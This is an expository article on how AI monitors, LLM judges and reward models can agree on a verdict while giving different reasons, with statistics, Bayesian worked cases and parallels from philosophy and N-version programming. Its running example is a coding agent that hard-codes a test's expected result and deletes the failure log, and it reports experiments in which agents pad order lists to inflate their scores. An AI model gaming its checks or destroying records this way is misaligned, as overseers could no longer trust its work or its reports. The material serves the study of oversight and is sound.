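# Agreement on the verdict and disagreement on the reason in AI oversight

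## Verdicts, reasons and the ways two overseers can differ

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write and do. Other AI systems now do much of this checking. They monitor coding agents, grade answers, and produce the scores developers use to train new models. Researchers usually test such a checker by counting how often its decisions match those of a person or another model. This count leaves out the reasons for each decision. If two checkers reject the same piece of code, one because of a real fault and the other because of a fault that doesn't exist, researchers count that as agreement.

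An *overseer* is any system that judges an AI's output or conduct. Its *verdict* is the decision it returns, such as flag or pass, complete or incomplete, or A better than B.

### What goes in and what comes out

A monitor watches an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. A monitor built on a large language model (LLM) usually receives the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), or both, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. It typically returns a suspicion score. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, the monitor is prompted to write its thoughts, then a summary, then a number from 0 to 100, where 50 means it has no idea. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave monitors a task description and the agent's final report, and in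 fuller versions a log of every action. Each monitor returned a score between 0 and 1, a category, the log entries that supported it, and an explanation. A score above a threshold becomes a flag, which can trigger automated safeguards or human review, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. Some monitors write nothing, such as activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. These probes are the first layer listed in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), followed by a model-based reviewer, further automated investigation and a human response.

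An LLM judge grades finished work. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark of judges for programming, writes the operation as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where the prompt combines the programming task p, one or more responses r and an instruction q, and J is the judgment returned. The judge scores a single response or picks the better of two. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also allows for labels, rankings and written rationales.

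Reward models supply the signal for training other models. A scalar reward model takes a query and one reply and returns a single number, s. To turn two such numbers into a preference, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which *CAMEL* (2026) sets out:

P(reply a preferred to reply b) = σ(s(a) − s(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is a probability with no accompanying text. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73.

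A generative reward model produces text. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model receives the user's prompt and two responses, writes an explanation, and ends with a token that names the winner. The reward is the log-probability the model gives to that token. Other designs produce more structured text. The model in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) returns its choice with an ordered list of single reasons, so that its trainers can score the reasons separately from the choice. Generative reward models differ from LLM judges mostly in whether someone trains another model on the output, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model.

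### The verdict, the stated reason and the operative reason

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a function that adds up invoices. One test fails because the function returns 118.80 for a sample invoice and the test expects 132.00. The agent submits a change that adds a line returning 132.00 whenever the input is that invoice, so the test passes but the arithmetic stays broken. The change also deletes the log of earlier test runs, which held the only record of the failure. Monitor A flags the change for hard-coding a test result, and Monitor B flags it for deleting a log.

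The hard-coded result, at least, is a common kind of cheating. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which trains a detector for it, lists hard-coded expected outputs, rewritten test assertions and special treatment of visible inputs among the ways coding agents exploit their graders.

Both monitors give the verdict "flag". The *stated reason* is the explanation an overseer writes for its verdict, here the hard-coding for Monitor A and the missing log for Monitor B. The *operative reason* is the feature of the input that produced the verdict, whether or not the overseer wrote it down. Monitor A might write about the hard-coded total when the number of deleted lines is what raised its score. The two reasons can differ in any overseer that writes explanations, and finding out whether they do requires separate experiments.

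A scalar reward model has an operative reason for its verdicts but no stated one, and its training does little to determine what the operative reason will be. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label records which reply won but not which quality decided it, so the model must rely on patterns shared by similar examples. If the better replies in the training data also tend to be longer, the model may learn to score replies by their length.

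A reason that fits its verdict isn't necessarily sound, because a model can argue coherently for a wrong answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, used an automatic check to identify which verdict each rationale implied when the judge contradicted the human label. In about 66% of these cases, the rationale implied the judge's own wrong verdict, and the check undercounts such cases.

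### Same or different verdict, same or different reason

Two overseers that judge the same item can agree or disagree on the verdict and, separately, on the reason. The code change can illustrate the four resulting combinations.

| | Same reason | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict** | Both monitors flag the hard-coded total. | Monitor A flags the hard-coded total; Monitor B flags the deleted log. |
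| **Different verdicts** | Both monitors report the hard-coded total; Monitor A flags it, Monitor B passes it as a placeholder. | Monitor A flags the hard-coded total; Monitor B passes the change because every test succeeds. |

Much of the evidence on how often these combinations occur comes from human annotators doing a task called natural language inference. They read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts annotators' written explanations into eight types of reasoning and compares the types with the labels. In one item, just four annotators produce all four combinations of same or different label and same or different reason. The premise reports that an author began with hunches about what goes wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that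 the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator chose "neutral" because the text doesn't say whether they were. Another gave the same reason ("It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic") but chose "contradiction". The other two also chose "contradiction", but they reasoned from general knowledge that an author who sets out to write on a subject, or who offers evidence, probably has realistic ideas about it.

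A shared label was weak evidence of a shared reason when Hong and colleagues compared pairs of explanations on two datasets. Where all four annotators had chosen the same label, 76% of the pairs on one dataset shared a type of reasoning, and 62% on the other. On that second dataset, the figure was only eight percentage points lower, at 54%, when the annotators had split over all three labels.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) kept the annotators the same and changed the evidence instead. Five people each judged 170 hypotheses twice, once against a text and once against an image, producing 850 pairs of explanations. Both the label and the reason changed in 414 pairs, neither changed in 234, and only the reason changed in 157. So among the pairs that kept their label and were clear enough to classify, about 40% had a new reason. The researchers had picked those 170 items because the pattern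 of disagreement shifted between text and image, so the share would probably be lower on ordinary items.

### Kinds of difference between reasons

"Different reasons" covers several situations, and they have little in common beyond the wording not matching.

Two overseers may make the same point in different words. "The function returns a constant for the test's invoice" and "the change special-cases the sample input" describe the same fault. Surface features are a poor guide to whether two reasons match. *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced the eight types of reasoning, shows annotators who highlighted different words to make the same point. It also shows annotators who highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but gave different reasons, one that people do not usually wear the two together and another that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Deciding whether two reasons match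 is therefore a separate measurement problem.

The reasons may instead be distinct, true and compatible. Monitor A's and Monitor B's reasons are of this kind, since the change both hard-codes a total and deletes a log. This seems to be common. In *LiTEx*, 61% of 1,002 items drew more than one type of reason for a single label, although the writers were explaining labels they had been given, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would have reached those labels themselves. Moral cases are especially likely to have several compatible reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked people and LLMs to judge conduct and to select the principles behind each judgment. On questions of duty, Claude matched the majority human verdict 94% of the time, but the principles that people and LLMs selected in that domain had an average overlap of only 0.235, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to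 1 (identical). The paper does not treat this as an error on either side, because a harmful act may also be dishonest or a breach of trust.

Overseers can also agree on every point but weigh the points differently. Suppose Monitor A considers the hard-coding serious and the missing log minor, and Monitor B thinks the reverse. Both flag the invoice change, so the difference doesn't show in their verdicts. They would disagree if asked whether a change that only hard-codes a total is worse than one that only deletes a log. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found this pattern in LLM judges. It compared 19 of them, in pairs, on which response won overall and on how the responses differed in particular attributes. Judges agreed on 92% of the attribute judgments when they picked the same winner, and on 86% even when they picked different winners.

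Two overseers can reach the same verdict for reasons that cannot both be true. One monitor might flag the invoice change because it deletes the log, and another because it keeps the log and writes false entries into it. At least one of them has misread the change. Human annotators also give incompatible reasons for the same label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), the paper behind one of the two datasets that Hong and colleagues used, describes an item on which some annotators took the premise and the hypothesis to concern the same event and others took them to concern separate events. Both groups chose the label "contradiction". Annotators gave very different explanations for the same label on 16 items, about 13% of the dataset, though not all of these involved incompatible readings.

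Finally, a reason may be false. In Kezendirane's experiment, an agent had to reconcile a set of delivery orders, and its visible score was the fraction of orders in its list that it had marked complete. In some scripted episodes, the agent padded the list with orders that nobody had asked for, then completed them, which raised the fraction. A monitor built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, given the full action log, flagged all 25 padded episodes in one test and none of 25 similar but honest ones. These verdicts were all correct, but every one of its explanations misdescribed the episode. In an earlier round, it reported that the agent had removed required orders when the agent had added surplus ones. When Kezendirane supplied a further list of what each action had changed, the same monitor also flagged 15 of the 25 honest episodes.

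A correct verdict that rests on a false, irrelevant or insufficient reason is *right for the wrong reason*. For reward models, *R-Align* (2026) calls this spurious correctness. The reason can be true and still not support the verdict. For example, if the build system wipes and recreates the invoice log every night, Monitor B's reason is true but proves nothing. Its flag is right only because of the hard-coded total, which it did not mention. Two monitors that give the same reason can also both be right for the wrong reason, since they can make the same false claim.

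### Why "fault" and "no fault" need different support

Let f₁, f₂, …, fₙ stand for all the faults a code change could have. The two possible verdicts then have different logical forms:

- fault: f₁ or f₂ or … or fₙ
- no fault: not f₁ and not f₂ and … and not fₙ

The "or" statement is true if at least one of its members is true. If the change hard-codes a test result, the flag is correct, whatever happened to the log. So Monitor A and Monitor B can give different reasons and both be fully justified, provided each names a real fault.

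A "no fault" verdict has no such short proof. Suppose both monitors pass a change, one because all tests succeed and the other because no file has gone missing. Both reasons may be true, but the hard-coded total still gets through because neither monitor looked for it. The two reasons together cover more than either alone, but how reliable the verdict is depends on everything the monitors checked and whether they carried each check through to its conclusion. Kezendirane's padded orders show how a pass can be wrong because a check stopped short of its conclusion. A monitor built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described the surplus orders correctly. One version of its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding progress. The monitor flagged none of the padded episodes, because it never connected the extra orders with the inflated fraction.

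Preferences are more like "no fault" verdicts. An error in reply A is not enough to make reply B better, since B may contain a worse one. The verdict depends on the balance of everything relevant in both replies, and a graded score depends on a similar balance.

### Counting agreement

The usual statistic for agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

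κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept its own overall rates but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For example, two monitors review 100 code changes. They both flag the same 10, both pass the same 80, and each flags 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90, so pₒ = 0.90. Each flags 15% overall, so pₑ = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61. If each monitor had flagged half of the changes, the same 90% agreement would have given κ = 0.80.

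*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of LLM judges for Korean customer support, reports an average kappa between judges from different providers of 0.55 with grading rules in Korean and 0.71 with rules in English. When the judges had to write a rationale before the verdict, kappa rose to 0.64 and 0.78, respectively. These figures measure agreement only on verdicts, so the rationales could still have differed. Hong and colleagues applied kappa to both labels and types of reason. They found strong agreement on the label among annotators who gave the same type of reason, but less agreement on the type of reason among those who gave the same label.

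Where a trusted answer exists, precision, recall and F1 are also common measures. Precision is the share of an overseer's flags that are correct. Recall is the share of real faults that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and is high only when both are high. In Kezendirane's main test, on 14 episodes with a known exploit and 44 honest ones, the Llama monitor with one of its prompts caught 13 exploits and raised 24 false alarms, giving a precision of 35%, a recall of 93% and an F1 of 0.51. The Gemini monitor caught 9 exploits and raised one false alarm, giving a precision of 90%, a recall of 64% and an F1 of 0.75.

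When researchers use these statistics to validate an overseer, they calculate all of them from verdicts. Monitor A flagged the invoice change for a hard-coded total and Monitor B flagged it for a deleted log. This counts as one agreement in kappa and one correct flag for each monitor in precision. The counts would be the same if the log had never existed and Monitor B had made up the deletion. Someone who reads both explanations can see that the monitors differ, and has to decide whether a shared verdict with different reasons is reassuring or a warning. Two separate lines of evidence may have led to the same conclusion, which ought to raise confidence in it. Or one of the monitors may be agreeing by accident and get the next change wrong.

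## What different reasons imply about a shared verdict

Different reasons weaken a shared flag if they are more common on good items than on bad ones, and strengthen it if they are more common on bad items. Suppose two monitors have both flagged a code change. Call the change bad if it has a real fault and good if it has none. The quantity to estimate is the ratio

R = P(different reasons | both flag, item bad) / P(different reasons | both flag, item good)

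where the vertical bar means "given that". R is a likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds:

odds that the item is bad, after reading the reasons = odds given two flags × R

Different reasons are a warning if R is below 1, reassuring if R is above 1, and uninformative about the verdict if R is exactly 1. Matching reasons always have the opposite effect, because the probabilities of matching and different reasons add up to 1 for bad items and also for good ones. So a reviewer can't count matching reasons as reassuring because both monitors saw the same thing, and also count different reasons as reassuring because the monitors reached the verdict separately.

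### Three constructed cases

These cases use invented numbers, chosen to show how R can change while each monitor's accuracy stays the same. Ten percent of changes are bad. Each monitor flags 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones. When it flags a bad change, it names a real defect with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives one of ten spurious reasons at random. On a good change, every reason is spurious. Unless stated otherwise, the two monitors' verdicts and reasons are independent of each other, given whether the change is bad or good. We also assume that a reader can always tell whether two reasons match.

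A change with a single flag is about as likely to be bad as good. Bad flagged changes make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of all changes and good flagged ones make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the chance that a flagged change is bad is 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.471.

Suppose first that each bad change has exactly one defect. Both monitors flag a bad change with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a good one with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The fraction of all changes that both monitors flag is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 for bad changes and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for good ones. A change that both monitors flag is therefore bad with probability 0.064 / 0.073 = 0.877.

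On a bad change, the reasons match if both monitors name the defect (0.9² = 0.81) or if both give a spurious reason and happen to pick the same one (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). That makes 0.811 for a match and 0.189 for a difference. On a good change, two random picks from ten match with probability 0.1 and differ with probability 0.9. So R = 0.189 / 0.9 = 0.21, and

P(bad | same reason) = (0.064 × 0.811) / (0.064 × 0.811 + 0.009 × 0.1) = 0.983

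P(bad | different reasons) = (0.064 × 0.189) / (0.064 × 0.189 + 0.009 × 0.9) = 0.599

Different reasons are a clear warning here, because there is only one true reason to find and ten false ones to make up. But 0.599 is higher than the 0.471 for a single flag, so the second monitor still adds some evidence.

If each bad change has five defects, and a monitor that names a real defect is equally likely to name any of them, two correct reasons match only a fifth of the time. The monitors flag as often as before, so two flags still give a 0.877 chance that the change is bad. The chance of a match on a bad change falls to 0.81 / 5 + 0.001 = 0.163, the chance of a difference rises to 0.837, and R = 0.837 / 0.9 = 0.93. The chance that the change is bad is then 0.921 if the reasons match and 0.869 if they differ, so reading the reasons hardly helps. With nine or more defects, R would rise just above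 1, because two monitors would match less often when they correctly flag a bad change than when they mistakenly flag a good one.

For the third case, go back to one defect per bad change but let the monitors share a weakness. Some good changes contain a lure, a harmless feature that looks like a fault to both monitors. A legitimate constant such as a tax rate might look like a hard-coded result, for example. Each monitor still flags 10% of good changes, but both now flag the same 5% together, where independent errors would have given 1%. When this happens, they name the same lure 90% of the time and give different reasons the other 10%. Good changes with two flags now make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of all changes, so two flags give only 0.064 / 0.109 = 0.587. On bad changes the monitors behave as in the one-defect case, so R = 0.189 / 0.1 = 1.89, and

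P(bad | same reason) = (0.064 × 0.811) / (0.064 × 0.811 + 0.045 × 0.9) = 0.562

P(bad | different reasons) = (0.064 × 0.189) / (0.064 × 0.189 + 0.045 × 0.1) = 0.729

| | One defect | Five defects | Shared lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different reasons, bad items | 0.189 | 0.837 | 0.189 |
| Different reasons, good items | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| R | 0.21 | 0.93 | 1.89 |
| Chance item is bad: two flags | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.587 |
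| Chance item is bad: same reason | 0.983 | 0.921 | 0.562 |
| Chance item is bad: different reasons | 0.599 | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The order reverses in the last column because the lure now usually produces matching reasons. This requires a strong lure. The monitors match on 81.1% of the bad changes that both flag, so they must match on more than 81.1% of the good ones. Most of the loss occurs before anyone reads a reason, when the lure cuts the value of two flags from 0.877 to 0.587. Different reasons recover only about half of that loss. If bad changes had five defects and good ones had the lure as well, the gap would be much wider, at about 0.20 for the same reason and 0.92 for different reasons.

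### Reasons that exclude each other

Pairs of reasons that can't both be true, such as that a log was deleted and that the same log was falsified, need their own estimate of R. Two monitors can give different reasons because each has found a real defect, but that can't be the explanation for these pairs.

In the five-defect case, when both monitors flag a bad change, they name two different real defects with probability 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648. They give different reasons, at least one of them spurious, with probability 0.189. A contradiction between the reasons rules out the case where both defects are real. If pairs containing a spurious reason contradict each other equally often on good and bad changes, that rate cancels out of the ratio, leaving R = 0.189 / 0.9 = 0.21. The chance that the change is bad then drops from 0.869 to 0.599, the same as with a single defect.

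Once contradictory reasons are separated out, reasons that are different but compatible become stronger evidence for the verdict. If a fifth of the pairs with a spurious reason are contradictory, the compatible pairs have R = (0.648 + 0.8 × 0.189) / (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.11, which gives 0.888. The nearly uninformative 0.869 was therefore an average over a few pairs that should worry a reviewer and many that are mildly reassuring.

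When two monitors give contradictory reasons, at least one reason is wrong, but the verdict may still be right. In the shared-lure case, under the same assumption, contradictory reasons have the same R of 1.89 as other different reasons, so they still raise confidence in the flag. If other evidence shows that someone must have either deleted the log or falsified it, the flag is correct whichever monitor is mistaken. The reasons deserve less trust than the verdict. At most one of them can be right, so if they are equally credible, neither can have more than a 0.5 chance of being right. If there is one defect and the monitors err independently, different reasons leave a 0.57 chance that one of the monitors has found it, or 0.285 for each, so a repair based on one explanation will probably fix the wrong thing.

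### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have long debated the intuition that different reasons strengthen a conclusion. Its general form is the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguish two kinds of diversity. Sources are diverse when whatever would make one unreliable wouldn't affect the other, and reports are diverse when they concern different testable aspects of the hypothesis. Two monitors that flag a change for different reasons have the second kind of diversity but may not have the first.

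Earlier Bayesian authors thought they had proved the thesis. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions by modelling doubt about the source explicitly. In their model a hypothesis has prior probability h. A testable consequence of it holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. An instrument reports on the consequence. With probability r the instrument is reliable and always reports correctly; otherwise it is a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the facts. After one positive report,

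P(hypothesis | report) = h[pr + a(1 − r)] / {h[pr + a(1 − r)] + (1 − h)[qr + a(1 − r)]}

With h, r and a at 0.5, p at 0.75 and q at 0.25, one report raises the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.625.

A second positive report about the same consequence can come from the same instrument or from an independent one. If r is the probability that an instrument is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable instrument, which reports at random, gives a positive report, then the independent instrument gives more support only if 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1. For example, suppose a hypothesis has even odds, the consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true, r is 0.2 and a is 0.1. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.96, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 0.92. The single instrument gives more support here because an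 unreliable one would rarely give two positive reports, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report from the same instrument, this time about a different consequence, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens mostly when the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable one often gives positive reports, and the consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. The second report is then mainly evidence that the instrument gives positive reports whether or not they are true. A monitor that reports a new problem each time someone runs it on the same change could fit this description.

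Much of the later debate concerns how to model an unreliable source. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replaced the randomizer with a source that has a systematic bias. The thesis then held again when fully independent sources were compared with fully dependent ones, but small increases in independence could still weaken confirmation. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) objected that Claveau's measure of degrees of independence was inconsistent.

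The results closest to the monitors come from Claveau and Grenier, who kept the biased source and varied what the reports were about. One example has two independent sources, each with a 0.5 chance of being reliable. An unreliable source has a 0.25 chance of a bias toward positive reports. Each consequence holds 25% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.66. A second raises it to 0.85 if it concerns the same consequence, but only to 0.79 if it concerns another. After the first report, the consequence it concerns has a probability of 0.43 and the other has a probability of 0.17, so a positive report about the other looks more like bias. In another example, both reports come from one source, and the second leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.79 if it repeats the first and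 lowers it to 0.67 if it concerns something else.

Such exceptions can occur only when p is below 1 − q, so that the consequence is better at ruling the hypothesis in than at ruling it out. Even then, they depend on the other values. They cover 18% of the possible combinations when the sources are independent and 28% when the reports share a source. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Particular software faults plausibly meet the condition, since any given fault is absent from most bad changes and nearly all good ones. That favours matching reasons, as in the one-defect case.

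Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, model less extreme sources. Their reliable source sometimes errs, and their biased source still responds somewhat to the truth. Whether two positive reports from one source outweigh reports from two sources then depends only on whether the biased or the unbiased source has the higher ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate, not on how likely the bias is. They also point out that the thesis fails for different reasons in different models. Repeated positive reports favour a true hypothesis together with a reliable instrument in Bovens and Hartmann's model, whereas in Osimani and Landes's they favour a true hypothesis together with a biased one. A general preference for variety therefore can't replace an estimate of how the particular overseers go wrong.

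### Condorcet's independence condition

The shared lure violates an assumption of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a well-known argument for trusting agreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, the theorem concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches certainty. If three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

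Voters can violate the independence condition without communicating. They may rely on the same witness, share concepts and methods, or sit in the same noisy room. If voters rely on the same witness, one voter's error is some evidence that the witness was misleading, which makes the others more likely to be wrong too. A theorist can restore independence by considering only cases in which these common causes are the same. But some of those cases will contain misleading evidence, and in them the typical voter is more often wrong than right, so the theorem's competence condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

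A revised theorem requires only that voters face helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches an upper limit equal to the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth plus half the chance that they favour neither side. Adding monitors that are misled by the same feature would not remove the false flags that feature causes.

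The entry treats diversity as a matter of independence. People who draw on different information and reason in different ways have less correlated errors, and they can be equally competent for different reasons. This is the strongest argument for finding different reasons reassuring, because they suggest that the two flags were not caused by the same misleading feature. The strength of that evidence depends on whether different mistakes really have separate causes.

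### Knight and Leveson's test of independent programs

Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs to the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Predictions of high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

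Students in graduate and senior classes wrote 27 versions of a program that had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Nine versions came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program.

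The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To find how often failures should coincide by chance, Knight and Leveson took each version's own failure rate pᵢ and calculated

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that no version fails on an input, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. This predicts about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs, and there were 1,255. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Versions from the two universities often failed on the same inputs, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the result.

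Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They cautioned that the result came from one small application, and that it undermined predictions based on independence but did not show that N-version programming was useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three. It also notes that a NASA-led team reached the same conclusion about independence with 20 other programs.

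AI programmers show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and obtained 48 versions that passed the screening. These versions produced 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty versions made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting by three versions still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

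Programs can fail on the same inputs because of different mistakes, which limits what we can infer from different reasons. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures of the 27 versions to their faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made apparently different errors, but their versions tended to fail on the same inputs because some special inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the problem. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson add that some of these faults were in entirely unrelated parts of the programs.

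Code review could work the same way. A good change may be so convoluted that both monitors misread it, each in its own way. Suppose the figures are the same as in the shared-lure case, with both monitors flagging 5% of good changes together, but each monitor picks its spurious reason at random. The monitors then give different reasons on 90% of the good changes they both flag, and R falls from 1.89 back to 0.21. The chance that the change is bad is 0.920 if they give the same reason and 0.230 if they give different ones. Two flags with different reasons are then weaker evidence of a fault than a single flag, which gives a chance of 0.471.

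## Measuring whether two reasons are the same

The calculations so far assumed that a reader can always tell whether two reasons match. With real explanations, that is often debatable. *Reason agreement* is the degree to which two overseers that judged the same item cite the same points. To measure it, researchers collect reasons in a fixed format, split them into single points, match the points and compute a score. They then need to know how high the score would be by chance, and whether the *matcher*, the person or model that decided which points match, was right. Often one of the two explanations is a *reference reason*, written by an expert or a trusted model, and the score measures how well the other explanation matches it.

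### Collecting reasons and splitting them into points

Older work avoided comparing meanings by comparing highlighted words. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, supplies texts in which people have marked the evidence for a label. A model marks its own evidence, and a marked passage counts as a match if its overlap with a human one is large enough:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

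The usual threshold for a match is 0.5. If a model marks six words and a person marks eight, with five in common, they have marked nine different words in total, so the overlap is 5/9 = 0.56 and the passages match. A program can calculate this without judging meaning. But a highlight only shows where the evidence is, and the annotators who marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" drew different conclusions from the same words. Highlights also fail when the fault is an omission, because there is nothing to mark. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical answer that a clinician and an LLM judge both called incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked advice about conditions such as preeclampsia.

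Comparing written reasons is easier if every overseer uses the same format. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text and had come up with its ideas. Each model had to list numbered observations and state which way each one pointed and how strongly, with an exact quotation and a justification. The model then weighed the evidence, named the decisive factor and gave its verdict. For example, one observation about a poem was that its butterfly wants to be a caterpillar again. This counted as medium-strength evidence of a human author because the idea seemed unusual and intuitive.

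Asking overseers for structured reasoning can change their verdicts. Desai and colleagues found that a prompt with structured reasoning raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on the origin of ideas from 92.0% to 96.6% on about 5,500 documents. Agreement on reasons measured this way therefore applies to overseers that must explain their verdicts, and the same models may behave differently when they return only a score.

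Free-text explanations have to be split into single points after they are written. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did this for expert reviewers' comments on pairs of replies, dropping general remarks and merging repetitions. The researchers kept only items with three to seven points. They read 93 of the resulting lists and found them faithful to the original comments.

### Matching and scoring

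The simplest score comes from a matcher that reads two whole explanations, without splitting them, and labels them the same, partly the same or different. DeLucia and colleagues used a model as the matcher. The score depends heavily on how partial matches count. Suppose that out of 100 shared verdicts, the reasons are the same for 25, partly the same for 35 and different for 40. Agreement is then 0.25 if only full matches count, 0.60 if partial matches count fully, and 0.425 if they count half. It is therefore best to report the share of pairs with each label.

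*Rationale Consistency*, the measure that *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces, works on single points. For every human point i and model point j, a matcher gives a score sᵢⱼ between 0 (no match) and 1 (full match). Each point may be used at most once, and the score for an item is the best total that any such pairing can reach, divided by the number of human points:

Rationale Consistency = (highest total of sᵢⱼ over one-to-one pairings) / (number of human points)

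The final figure is the average over all items. When points overlap, taking the best single match first can give a lower total than the best overall pairing. Suppose one model point fits human point 1 perfectly (1.0) and human point 2 almost as well (0.9), while a second model point fits only human point 1 (0.8). Taking the perfect match first leaves the second model point unmatched, so the total is 1.0. Pairing the first model point with human point 2 and the second with human point 1 gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

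In the paper's example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress and with a limit of 100, which the reviewer took to mean characters. The reviewer preferred reply B and made four points:

- Reply A never names the product.
- Reply A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Reply A exceeds the limit.
- Reply B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

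OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred B. o3 noticed that A broke the limit and left out the name, and that B, the winner, omitted "in advance". It recovered three of the four points and scored 3/4 = 0.75. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters. It scored 0/4 = 0.

o3-mini's point about the heading nearly matches the reviewer's point, since both concern the limit. But o3-mini relied on the heading's claim, whereas the reviewer discussed the actual length of A. A matcher that gave half credit would have raised o3-mini's score to 0.125. Scores also depend on how the human review was split into points. A's first advertisement has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them, so the points about hashtags and length are closely related. If GPT-5 had merged them, o3 could have scored 3/3.

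Rationale Consistency is a form of recall, because it asks how much of the reference the model recovered and ignores whatever else the model wrote. This suits a comparison with an expert, whose list is the standard. Two monitors have equal standing, so a symmetric score is more natural. Desai and colleagues use *Evidence F1*:

Evidence F1 = 2G / (2G + Uₐ + U_b)

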